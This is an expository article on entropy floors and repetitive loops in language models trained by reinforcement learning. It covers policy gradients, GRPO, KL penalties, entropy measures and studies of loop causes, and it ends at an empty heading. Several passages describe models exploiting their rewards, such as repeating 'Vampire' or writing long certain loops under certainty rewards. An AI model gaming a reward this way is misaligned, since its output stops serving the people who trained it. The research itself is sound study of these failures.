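# Entropy floors against repetitive output in language models trained by reinforcement learning

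## Training text generators by reward, and measuring their entropy

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model by scoring the text it produces and making high-scoring text more likely. Models trained this way sometimes repeat the same word or phrase over and over. One possible remedy is an entropy floor, a penalty that applies when a model becomes too certain of its next word. The term is not settled, and most of the evidence about it comes from researchers who wanted their models to keep trying different solutions, few of whom set out to stop repetition.

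Training by reward can make a language model repeat itself. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, using a reward of 1 for any output containing the word "Vampire" and 0 for any other. Under the simplest training algorithm, the model would begin with "The" or "Ancestral" and then repeat "Vampire" until it reached the limit of 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), even though one occurrence already earned the full reward.

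The same experiments produced a second failure that is easy to confuse with this one. When the reward came from a classifier for very positive text, the simplest algorithm again repeated itself within single outputs ("Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance"). A variant that multiplied the reward by GPT-2's original probability for the text instead produced the same fluent sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples. This loss of variety across outputs is called mode collapse, as distinct from a loop, which is repetition within one output.

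Language models newer than GPT-2 still sometimes get stuck in repetitive loops. *LZ Penalty* (2025) includes a screenshot of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looping in the code editor Cursor, and describes such incidents as uncommon. The screenshot doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused the loop. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) can connect repetition to reinforcement learning because it tracked models during training. With two of the reward models it tested, reward rose quickly while outputs grew repetitive and accuracy fell.

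### From next-token probabilities to a reward

A language model works from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model computes a score z_j for every token j in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

A sampler draws one token at random from this next-token distribution and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the next position. Lowering the temperature T concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 1 have probabilities 0.875 and 0.125 at T = 2.

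Reinforcement learning treats text generation as a series of decisions. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps the terms as follows. The state s_t is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token y_t, and the policy π is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. An episode ends at a special end token or at a maximum length. The reward is a number assigned to the output, usually only once it is complete. It may come from a fixed rule (such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests), from a model of human preferences, or from another language model acting as judge. Most research on entropy uses fixed-rule rewards, an approach called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

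A raw reward is hard to interpret on its own. If every answer to an easy question receives a reward of 1, that reward is no reason to prefer any of them. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, such as the expected reward, from the raw reward. The difference is called the advantage, A.

The policy gradient converts advantages into changes to the model. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, write it as

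∇J = E[ Σ_t A_t ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) ]

where J is the expected reward and E an average over sampled outputs. The model writes some outputs and the scorer rates them. For each token it wrote, the algorithm works out which change in the parameters would have made that token more likely. It then moves the parameters that way if the advantage is positive and the opposite way if it is negative, in proportion to its size. REINFORCE, the algorithm behind the Vampire outputs, is the most basic version.

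Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how much a single batch of outputs can change the policy. It computes the ratio r of a token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote it. It then maximises the smaller of r·A, where A is the token's advantage, and the same product with r clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, if a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.50, raising it above 0.60 brings no further gain. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, which estimates the expected reward.

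Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops that second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a pointless phrase in a correct solution gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem.

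The Vampire reward had no term for sensible English, and a KL penalty is the usual way to add one. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model π_ref, and maximises

E[ reward ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the policy's own outputs y. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours text that the reference model considers unlikely. As Khalifa and colleagues note, the ideal policy under this objective gives each text a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(reward/β). With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 makes a text about 7.4 times as likely relative to unrewarded text, and the odds among rewarded texts stay as they were. On paper, then, an ordinary sentence about a vampire beats the loop comfortably. Actual training did less well.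 Their KL-penalised baseline wrote fluent text in the very-positive test, but two sentences made up 7,978 of its 10,000 samples.

Many recent training runs omit the KL penalty or keep it weak. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) explains that the aim is to let long reasoning develop, and warns that the model can then drift far from where it started. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model that writes code for graphics processors, tried a KL penalty because the model's outputs had become repetitive and nonsensical, but the reward stopped improving even with a coefficient of 0.001. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, attributes repetition to two causes, a weak KL penalty and a reward for surface features such as length or keywords.

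### One word for several quantities

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the next-token distribution at position t, the token entropy is

H_t = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

with natural logarithms, which give a result in nats. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. A split of 0.98 and 0.02 gives 0.020 + 0.078, about 0.098 nats. A certain token gives 0. The exponential of H_t is a handy translation, since it gives the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty: 2 in the first case, about 1.1 in the second and 1 in the last.

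H_t describes the whole distribution and does not depend on which token the sampler draws, so the same word can appear at high entropy in one place and near zero in another. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues computed H_t for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote in answer to competition mathematics problems. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which suggests that near-certainty about the next token is normal in a working model. Only a fifth had more than 0.672 nats, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss. These uncertain positions tended to hold words like "however" or "suppose", which can change the direction of an argument, while the near-certain positions held word endings, code fragments and pieces of formulas.

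Averaging H_t over positions, outputs and prompts gives the mean policy entropy, the quantity most papers plot. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, this mean started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and settled near zero, a fall known as entropy collapse. They were concerned about exploration, because a policy that always makes the same choice cannot find a better one, and did not study loops. The mean is also a poor way to detect a loop, because fifty looping tokens at zero entropy in a 5,000-token answer lower that answer's average by only about one per cent.

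Token-frequency entropy applies the same formula to the share of the finished text that each distinct token takes up. A text of 25 identical tokens scores 0, and a text of 25 different ones scores log 25, or 3.22 nats. When a model recites a memorised poem, the text can have high token-frequency entropy while H_t stays near zero throughout. *ENTRA* (2026) computes the measure over prompt and response together and trains a model to increase it. The aim is to cut redundant reasoning, which is much closer to stopping loops than to preserving exploration.

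There is also the entropy of the whole output, treated as a single random object Y. The chain rule connects it to the token entropies:

H(Y | prompt) = Σ_t E[ H_t ]

where positions after the end of an output count as zero. Outputs of exactly 100 tokens with an average of 0.25 nats per position have a sequence entropy of 25 nats. No term in the sum can be negative, so the total reaches zero only if the policy is certain at every position it visits. A policy that put all its probability on that one sentence about journalism would have H_t = 0 throughout, without any loop. Low token entropy accompanies mode collapse too, and by itself cannot tell the two apart.

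Papers do not always keep these measures separate. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "trajectory-level entropy" for a score computed from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, which varies from sample to sample even when the policy does not change. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports an answer entropy, computed from how often each final answer appears among 32 attempts at a question, so 32 differently worded solutions that reach the same answer have an answer entropy of zero.

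### The floor, the bonus and the argument for a floor

An entropy floor is a minimum level of entropy, enforced by a penalty or constraint that acts only below it. The older entropy bonus rewards entropy at every level, even when the policy is already scattered. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that wrote coherent solution steps before training. After training with a strong bonus, it wrote largely meaningless strings, with high entropy at almost every position.

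The one-sided version has been published. The penalty in *PAEC* (2026) is zero while average entropy over selected positions stays above a bound, and grows as entropy drops below it. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) uses the term "entropy floor" and reports that when the bound was lowered partway through training, entropy fell quickly and levelled off at the new value. *PAEC* is aimed at entropy collapse, and the result in *Entropy Regularizing Activation* shows that a floor can hold entropy up, but neither result shows that a floor stops loops.

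To recommend a floor for that purpose, one has to accept four premises:

1. Loops show up as low token entropy.
2. Holding entropy up prevents them.
3. The cost in reward is acceptable.
4. The resulting text is readable.

There is decent reason to think loops and low entropy go together. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) summarises earlier findings that a phrase becomes more probable each time a model repeats it, which should lower H_t as a loop continues. Jin and colleagues add some evidence from training. When they rewarded a small reasoning model for its own certainty, its repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, compared with 0.002 under ordinary GRPO. But its outputs also shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, so repetition was one of several symptoms. A penalty on every low-entropy token would mostly affect word endings and formulas, if the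 figures for Qwen3-8B are typical.

An entropy floor can make long runs of one token much less likely. If each repeat has a probability of 0.98, a run of 25 happens about 60 per cent of the time; at 0.5 it happens about three times in a hundred million. But a policy that chose between "Wikileaks" and "from" with equal probability at each step would have an entropy of 0.693 nats and still write rubbish. Khalifa and colleagues got similar results when they rewarded GPT-2 for the word "Wikileaks", with outputs that repeated "Wikileaks", "from", "of" and "by" in varying order. They did not report token entropy for those outputs, so we don't know how certain the policy was at each step.

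How much an entropy floor lowers the reward depends partly on what the reward measures. A constraint cannot raise the best score a policy can reach, but it may help training find a good policy it would otherwise have missed. If the model had been earning reward through repetitive loops, a lower score may even be a good sign.

The readability premise is probably the weakest of the four, because entropy can do harm at the wrong positions. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature separately for uncertain and near-certain positions. Raising it at the uncertain positions gave much better scores than raising it at the near-certain ones, where the extra randomness could produce nonsense. They changed the temperature during generation, not training, so the parallel with an entropy floor is loose.

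## Why a model trained on reward starts to repeat itself

Whether an entropy floor can stop loops depends on what causes them, and there are at least four causes. First, a policy that only maximises reward writes only its top-scoring outputs. Second, the training steps towards such a policy usually make the model more certain of each next token. Third, language models tend to copy text that has already repeated, with or without reinforcement learning. Fourth, some rewards are higher for repetitive text. The first two explain why a model becomes certain of its next token, but only the last two explain why that token continues a loop.

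### The best policy under reward alone

Suppose that training worked perfectly and found the policy with the highest possible expected reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out what that policy would look like. They treat each complete output x as a single option with probability π(x) and reward r(x), so the expected reward is

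J(π) = Σ_x π(x) r(x)

Call the highest available reward r*. Because the probabilities sum to one, this is the same as

J(π) = r* − Σ_x π(x) (r* − r(x))

Every term in the second sum is zero or positive, so J reaches r* only if each output scoring below r* has probability zero. If exactly one output has the top score, the optimal policy produces that output every time, so its token entropy is zero at every position in the output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it is the extreme case of mode collapse.

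Training on reward favours the best output even when its lead is small. If one output scores 1.00 and another 0.99, a policy that splits evenly between them has an expected reward of 0.995, and training can still raise it by moving the remaining probability to the better output. Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum would be just as narrow if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training sampled every possible output equally often. They list earlier work on translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which maximising reward had made text less fluent and less varied. They see value in a full distribution even for translation, where they accept there is a case for needing only the best output, because the distribution shows how uncertain the model is and because a model's single most likely output is often poor.

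The argument does not fully explain loops, because the surviving output is a loop only if a loop has the top score. Ties weaken the argument further. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, thousands of differently worded outputs may share the top score, and J is the same however the policy divides its probability among them. Entropy still collapses under such rewards. Since the objective permits a varied policy, the cause must lie in the training steps.

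### How a training step changes entropy

Take one position, with scores z_j and temperature 1. If a training step changes each score by a small amount Δz_j, differentiating the entropy formula gives

ΔH_t ≈ −Σ_j p_j (log p_j + H_t) Δz_j = −Cov(log p_j, Δz_j)

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the next-token distribution. It is positive when the scores that rise most belong to tokens that were already likely. Entropy then falls.

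The next step is to ask how training changes the scores. Under the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the distribution, each score moves by η·A_j, where η is the learning rate and A_j is the token's advantage. Substituting this gives the form that appears in *No Free Lunch* (2025):

ΔH_t ≈ −η Cov(log p_j, A_j)

Entropy falls when log-probability and advantage are positively correlated. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each advantage by the token's probability, so the covariance is between log p_j and p_j·A_j, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) states. The two versions usually give the same direction of entropy change, but they can differ when there are three or more tokens.

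Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which is an entropy of 0.500 nats, and only the likely token earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, and the covariance of log-probability and advantage is 0.222. A natural-gradient step with η = 0.1 lowers the entropy to about 0.478. If only the unlikely token earns the reward, the advantages and the covariance change sign, and the entropy rises to about 0.523. Reward-based training therefore raises entropy whenever it corrects a confident mistake.

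In practice the covariance is mostly positive. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* attributes this to tokens that have both high probability and high advantage, which makes sense for a model that is already fairly good at its task. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that entropy fell sharply early in many runs with no measures to prevent it, and fit a formula linking entropy to performance. Like nearly everyone who has studied this covariance, they were concerned with exploration.

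The formula is an approximation for small steps, and it treats the scores at each position as if training could adjust them independently. A real network uses the same parameters at every position, and most training runs use an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales the gradient. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared the covariance with the actual changes in entropy and found that the correlation was generally small. They suspected that this was because the theory assumes plain gradient descent. The covariance explains well which direction entropy tends to move, but it does not reliably predict the size of the change in a given step.

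### Which tokens drive the fall

In the 2026 version of the same paper, Jin, Gao and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing which tokens could influence the model. They start from the gradient for a single sampled token. If that token has probability p and advantage A, the update changes its score in proportion to (1 − p)·A and the score of every other token in proportion to −A times that other token's probability. A positive advantage therefore raises the sampled token's score and lowers the others, while a negative advantage does the reverse. They argue that, because models mostly write likely tokens, positive advantages concentrate the distribution and negative ones spread it.

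Frequent sampling leads to repetition only if likely tokens also tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones, which is what the covariance measures. If every token had the same positive advantage, the upward and downward pushes on each token's score would cancel on average.

To test the idea, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using only tokens with positive or zero advantage in one run and only tokens with negative or zero advantage in another. They also varied PPO-style clipping and the number of updates per batch of answers. The model's entropy before training was 0.366 nats. Standard GRPO here means four updates per batch and a ratio clipped to between 0.80 and 1.20.

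| Training run by Jin, Gao and colleagues | Entropy after training (nats) | Average accuracy on five maths tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and zero advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 |
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| GRPO without clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 |
| GRPO with one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 |
| GRPO with the upper limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| Negative and zero advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 |

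The two one-sided runs have almost the same accuracy, but their entropy differs by a factor of about 60, in the direction the theory predicts.

Clipping contributes to the loss of entropy because its upper limit is a ratio. A token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.90 can rise to 1. A higher limit gives rare tokens more room, and entropy rose in the run that used one. But clipping is not the root cause, because entropy fell well below its starting value in the run without it. Entropy also fell with one update per batch, when there is nothing to clip because the model has not yet moved away from the version that wrote the answers.

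Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, blame a narrower group of tokens, the ones a model has already mastered. A token counts as mastered if it appears in an answer that earned a reward of 1 and the model gave it a probability above a high threshold, set at 0.99 in the experiment. By the gradient above, the score of each such token rises by at most a hundredth of the advantage, before the learning rate is applied, but there are a great many of these tokens. More than half the tokens that Wang and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B were certain enough to qualify, if they came from correct answers. When Du and colleagues left mastered tokens out of training, entropy rose over time in three Qwen3 models, whereas it fell in the runs that used every token.

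Another possible explanation for that result is that removing mastered tokens removes part of the training signal from positive advantages, which gives negative advantages relatively more weight. Jin, Gao and colleagues got a milder effect by discarding the gradients of a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens. Entropy was 0.058 nats, compared with 0.018 under standard GRPO. Mastered tokens may well matter most, but a fair test would compare removing them with removing an equally influential random set of positive-advantage tokens.

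### Certainty without loops

Both teams wanted to preserve exploration, and their experiments do not show that falling entropy produces loops. The standard GRPO run suggests that it often doesn't. Average accuracy rose from 20.4 to 45.0 per cent while entropy fell to 0.018 nats, equivalent to choosing among 1.02 equally likely tokens. The model could hardly have more than doubled its score if it had spent most of its answers repeating a phrase.

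The model had also become certain of wrong answers. Jin, Gao and colleagues found that training raised the probability of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them. This poor calibration is a problem, but a confidently wrong proof can still be readable and free of repetition, so something else must make the model confident in repeating itself.

### Repetition feeds on itself

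A model repeats itself partly because of the text it has just written. Language models got stuck in loops even before reinforcement learning became a standard part of their training, especially under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that kept repeating the sentence "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". Ari Holtzman and colleagues had already noticed a positive feedback loop in such cases, and Xu, Liu and colleagues set out to measure it.

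Their model had 750 million parameters and was trained only to predict text from Wikipedia articles. They fed it a sentence repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. In the second copy, more than 90 per cent of the tokens were already more probable than in the first. The probability then rose with almost every further copy until it levelled off. They tested 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and even the random strings became more probable with repetition. Sentences that started out more probable rose faster and levelled off at a higher probability.

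Human writers seldom repeat themselves this way, and only about 0.02 per cent of the sentences in the Wikipedia data repeat the one before. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut. When the current words match an earlier passage, it copies whatever came next. This is often useful, since names and set phrases recur in ordinary documents. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace the problem to the training data and report a strong correlation between repetition there and in the output. When they selectively blocked attention to repeated words during training, loops became much rarer. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, because a model can learn to copy from repeated words and phrases and then start copying whole sentences. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on language models that transcribe documents, describes the same feedback for single tokens.

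Entropy collapse makes repetition harder to escape. Random sampling normally breaks a loop because the model sometimes draws a different token. As the distribution sharpens, sampling becomes more like greedy decoding and this happens less often. If a ten-token sentence has started to repeat and each token has a probability of 0.9, the model completes another copy 35 per cent of the time. At 0.99 it does so 90 per cent of the time, and at 0.999 it does so 99 per cent of the time, which means about a hundred further copies on average before it escapes. An increase in certainty that would barely change the mean policy entropy can therefore turn a brief repetition into a long loop.

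### Loops in Gemma 4

Recent models still have this problem. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied four models from Google's Gemma 4 family, which loop when asked for long factual lists. They ran eight prompts, including requests for the 88 constellations and the episodes of *The Wire*, with eight random seeds each, both with and without the models' thinking mode. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and could write up to 1,536 tokens.

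| Gemma 4 model | Loops with thinking on (of 64) | Loops with thinking off (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 7 |
| E4B | 6 | 8 |
| 26B | 6 | 4 |
| 31B | 13 | 1 |

Loops appeared in 51 of 512 outputs, or about 10 per cent, on prompts that the researchers chose because they cause trouble. In the worst case, E2B looped in seven of eight attempts to list the constellations with thinking off. One list was mostly correct for 47 entries, then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. The researchers call this a soft loop, since the numbering continued normally and the text was not an exact repeat. In a tight loop, the model writes an identical phrase until it runs out of room.

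Looping depends heavily on the prompt. Lazaridis and colleagues detected 46 loops in 256 outputs when they used new seeds and reworded versions of four of the original prompts. They detected none in 128 outputs from two new prompts, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements. In a check against human judgement on 81 outputs, about 88 per cent of the loops their automatic detector flagged were real, and it caught about 82 per cent of the real ones.

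When allowed to write several thousand tokens, the two larger models also showed what the paper calls doom looping, where a model keeps revising a fact it can't settle. In one output, the model kept returning to the same episode title, wrote that it was looping, and continued. The researchers think a gap in the model's knowledge may be responsible, though their experiments do not establish this. If they are right, some loops begin because the model has no good next token to write, and training it to be less certain would not supply the missing fact.

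All four models had already gone through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the looping came from the original text prediction and how much from later stages. The study does show that loops still occur in 2026 models under ordinary random sampling, and that a model can do well on one list and badly on another.

### When the reward favours repetition

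A reward can favour loops without anyone intending it to. The Vampire reward was merely indifferent to repetition. Rewards for certainty go further. Some researchers use them to train models on problems that have no answer key, in the hope that confident answers tend to be correct. One such reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and |y| is its length in tokens. *No Free Lunch* puts this reward into the covariance formula. The advantage now rises with log-probability by design, so each update should lower entropy. If all answers have the same length, the covariance is just the variance of the log-probability divided by that length, which can never be negative. Entropy then has no reason to stop falling until the sampled answers are all equally probable.

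A loop is an efficient way to increase the reward because the reward is an average. If a 1,000-token answer has an average entropy of 0.25 nats, adding 7,000 looping tokens at 0.001 nats each lowers the average to about 0.032 nats. The answer then looks far more certain, even though the useful part hasn't changed. A short, formulaic answer can also score well, so a certainty reward could push a model towards very long or very short outputs.

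Jin, Zhao and colleagues saw both outcomes in their 2026 study of certainty rewards for code. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, sampling 16 answers per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long. Four runs each rewarded a different measure of the model's certainty, and a fifth used ordinary GRPO with real test cases. The default setup had no KL penalty and used each batch of answers for one round of updates. They then varied these settings one at a time.

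The worst result came from rewarding low token entropy and using each batch for three rounds of updates. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, peaked at 15.8 per cent after 20 steps and ended at 8.3 per cent. By then the average answer was about 8,174 tokens long, so nearly every answer must have reached the length limit. The paper's trajectory entropy, here the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, had fallen to about 0.007, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99.3 per cent per token. A model that writes 8,000 tokens at such high probability and hardly ever finishes is very probably looping. The paper calls the outputs degenerate but lists no repetition ratio for this run, so the looping is an inference.

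Another experiment in the study gives direct evidence of repetition. When the team trained on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems themselves, the run that rewarded the gap between the two most likely tokens reached a repetition ratio of 0.18, while the runs with the other certainty rewards stayed below 0.05.

With 8 or 12 sampled answers per problem instead of 16, training on the token-entropy reward collapsed into short outputs, of under 1,400 tokens, rather than long ones. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 had a similar effect. Outputs shrank to about 1,038 tokens, and accuracy peaked at 16.0 per cent but still ended at 12.7. The penalty slowed the growth of certainty in several other runs but did not prevent collapse. These details should be treated with some caution, because the paper is inconsistent about its default runs. According to the main text, all four certainty rewards shortened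 the answers, but according to the appendix, three of them lengthened answers towards the limit.

One certainty reward did work on the larger Qwen3-4B, where it reached 41.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6 for GRPO with test cases. But on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model's confidence was apparently a worse guide than chance. In a set of runs with a 16,384-token limit, the best certainty reward reached only 14.5 per cent, compared with 15.2 for a purely random reward.

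### How the causes combine

Ordinary training can plausibly lead to loops because updates sharpen the next-token distribution, mostly around tokens that were already likely. When the model repeats a phrase, perhaps because it can't predict what comes next, the repetition makes another copy more probable. The loop continues because the model is now less likely to sample an unlikely token that would break the pattern. If the looping answer scores above average, the next GRPO update strengthens the loop along with everything else in the answer. An entropy floor would limit the sharpening but wouldn't change the model's tendency to copy or the reward.

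A reward for correct answers usually discourages long loops, since an answer that runs out of tokens before reaching a solution gets no reward. This may be why repetition stayed rare in the GRPO run with test cases. But a model can loop for a while, recover and still get the right answer, in which case the looping tokens get credit along with the rest. And if all 16 answers to a problem loop and fail, every advantage is zero, so that problem does not discourage looping.

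An established loop is also hard to unlearn, because the gradient on a token's own score shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For the same negative advantage, the push against a token at probability 0.999 is 500 times weaker than the push against one at 0.5. In an indirect test of recovery, Jin, Zhao and colleagues gave models trained on certainty rewards 40 further steps of GRPO with test cases. After 50 steps on one of these rewards, a model recovered to 15.1 per cent accuracy, about the same as GRPO from scratch, but after 105 steps it reached only 12.0. A model trained on the token-entropy reward recovered almost fully even after 105 steps. The collapsed models were writing short answers, so it is still unclear how well a model recovers once it has learned to loop.

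## Whether low token entropy is a sign of repetition

The case for an entropy floor begins with the premise that loops show up as low token entropy. If low entropy always meant repetition, a threshold on H_t would double as a loop detector. But a model can be certain without repeating itself, and it can repeat itself without being certain, which gives four kinds of case:

| | The text repeats | The text does not repeat |
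|---|---|---|
| Low token entropy | An established loop | An exact quotation, code syntax, the end of a long word |
| Higher token entropy | The first rounds of a loop, or one idea in many wordings | Varied prose |

A threshold on token entropy correctly separates established loops from varied prose. It wrongly flags quotations and code as repetitive, and it misses loops that are just starting and repetition through paraphrase.

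### Established loops

Token entropy is low in established loops. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B looped on 56 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition. Its token entropy fluctuated during normal reasoning and dropped abruptly towards zero when a loop began, whether the model was repeating sentences or digits. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured a rise in certainty over repeated copies of a sentence, and *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports the same rise.

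Older evidence suggests that the amount of repetition also increases with the model's certainty. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) measured the cross-entropy of 200-token texts that GPT-2 generated under several sampling methods. Cross-entropy averages −log p over the tokens the model wrote, whereas H_t averages it over every token the model might have written. The two agree on average if the sampler draws from the model's full distribution, but most of these samplers cut off unlikely tokens.

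Repetition fell almost linearly as cross-entropy rose, and this relationship barely depended on the sampling method or the temperature. Repeats of longer word sequences nearly vanished when cross-entropy was above 2.5 to 3 bits, or about 1.7 to 2.1 nats. Single words still recurred, which is unavoidable in English.

These figures describe GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and do not give a threshold for newer models. By GPT-2's standard, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Jin, Gao and colleagues trained would have been repeating itself throughout training, yet its accuracy more than doubled. It is also unclear whether low entropy causes repetition or results from it. Choosing only likely tokens encourages loops, but a loop also makes its own tokens more likely, which lowers the cross-entropy of the text containing it.

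### Certainty that ordinary text needs

Low entropy at a single token is almost useless as a sign of a repetitive loop, because ordinary text also contains many tokens that are easy to predict, such as the end of "Constantinople" after "Constantino" or a closing bracket in code. In the Qwen3-8B sample that Wang, Yu and colleagues collected, 50.64 per cent of tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats. Suppose a 5,000-token answer contains a 50-token loop, and every token in the loop falls below that threshold. If the rest of the answer matches the sample, about 2,507 other tokens also fall below it, so the loop accounts for only about 2 per cent of the low-entropy tokens.

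Raising the threshold does not solve this. If a looping token has a probability of 0.99 and one alternative has the remaining 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats, which a threshold of 0.01 nats would miss. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 nats. A threshold high enough to catch that loop would flag between 51 and 80 per cent of ordinary tokens, because only a fifth of the tokens in the sample were above 0.672 nats.

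Reinforcement learning seems to leave this pattern largely in place. Wang, Yu and colleagues, who were studying exploration, trained Qwen3-14B for 1,360 steps and looked at the 20 per cent of positions where the trained model was least certain. About 87 per cent of these were also among the least certain 20 per cent for the model before training. Entropy at the near-certain positions changed little. The researchers think that most tokens must follow patterns learned from the original training text for the language to be fluent, and that only a minority leave room for exploration.

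When mean entropy collapses, a threshold becomes even less informative. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a mean of 0.018 nats under GRPO, and because entropy can't be negative, at least 82 per cent of its tokens must have been below 0.1 nats. A floor for individual tokens would flag most of a good answer. This is a strong reason to apply a floor only at selected positions, as *PAEC* does.

Low token entropy can also be a sign of quotation rather than repetition. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared 50-character snippets of model output that matched existing web text with snippets that did not. The matching snippets had lower perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) on average, meaning their tokens were more predictable. In the human writing included in the same analysis, the two most predictable snippets were rows of underscores.

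Some repetition is intentional, as with those underscores. One seventh, written to 60 decimal places, is the block 142857 ten times over, and a model that writes this has done the division correctly. Even a perfect repetition detector would need a way to tell whether the repetition belongs there.

### Certainty and vocabulary

A model that recites a memorised book is nearly certain of every token, so its token entropy is low, but the token-frequency entropy of the text is normal for human writing. A model that keeps repeating one word has low entropy on both measures. Token-frequency entropy can therefore help to distinguish recitation from a loop when token entropy cannot.

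Token-frequency entropy can also miss repetition. If each word counts as one token, "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has an entropy of 2.04 nats. Ten copies in a row also score 2.04, because every word keeps the same share of the text, whereas 90 different words would score 4.50. The loop is detectable only when the score is compared with those of other texts of similar length.

In a long sample, token-frequency entropy is normally at least as high as the average H_t, because averaging many next-token distributions gives one at least as spread out as they are on average. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how certain the model was, as the book shows. A low score limits the average H_t, but the limit can be high. A text that only shuffles four words, like some of the "Wikileaks" outputs, could have an average H_t of up to log 4, or 1.39 nats. Only a fifth of Qwen3-8B's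 tokens had an entropy above half that.

An informal experiment from 2025 used token-frequency entropy to test whether reinforcement learning makes models compress their reasoning. If each token carried more information, the reasoning should have used a wider spread of tokens. But the reasoning of a Qwen3-4B model trained by reinforcement learning had about 0.7 bits (0.49 nats) less entropy than that of an instruction-tuned version asked to think before answering. This is equivalent to dividing the number of equally common tokens by about 1.6. Reasoning from Qwen3-8B also had lower entropy than both its final answers and text from its base model.

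Reasoning may use a narrower vocabulary simply because it can do without the varied adjectives and other decoration found in answers written for a user, so the narrower vocabulary is not evidence of loops. The experiment compared finished models, not successive stages of one training run, and one of its comparisons used models from different generations, so it can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. It also did not measure H_t.

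### Early loops and paraphrase

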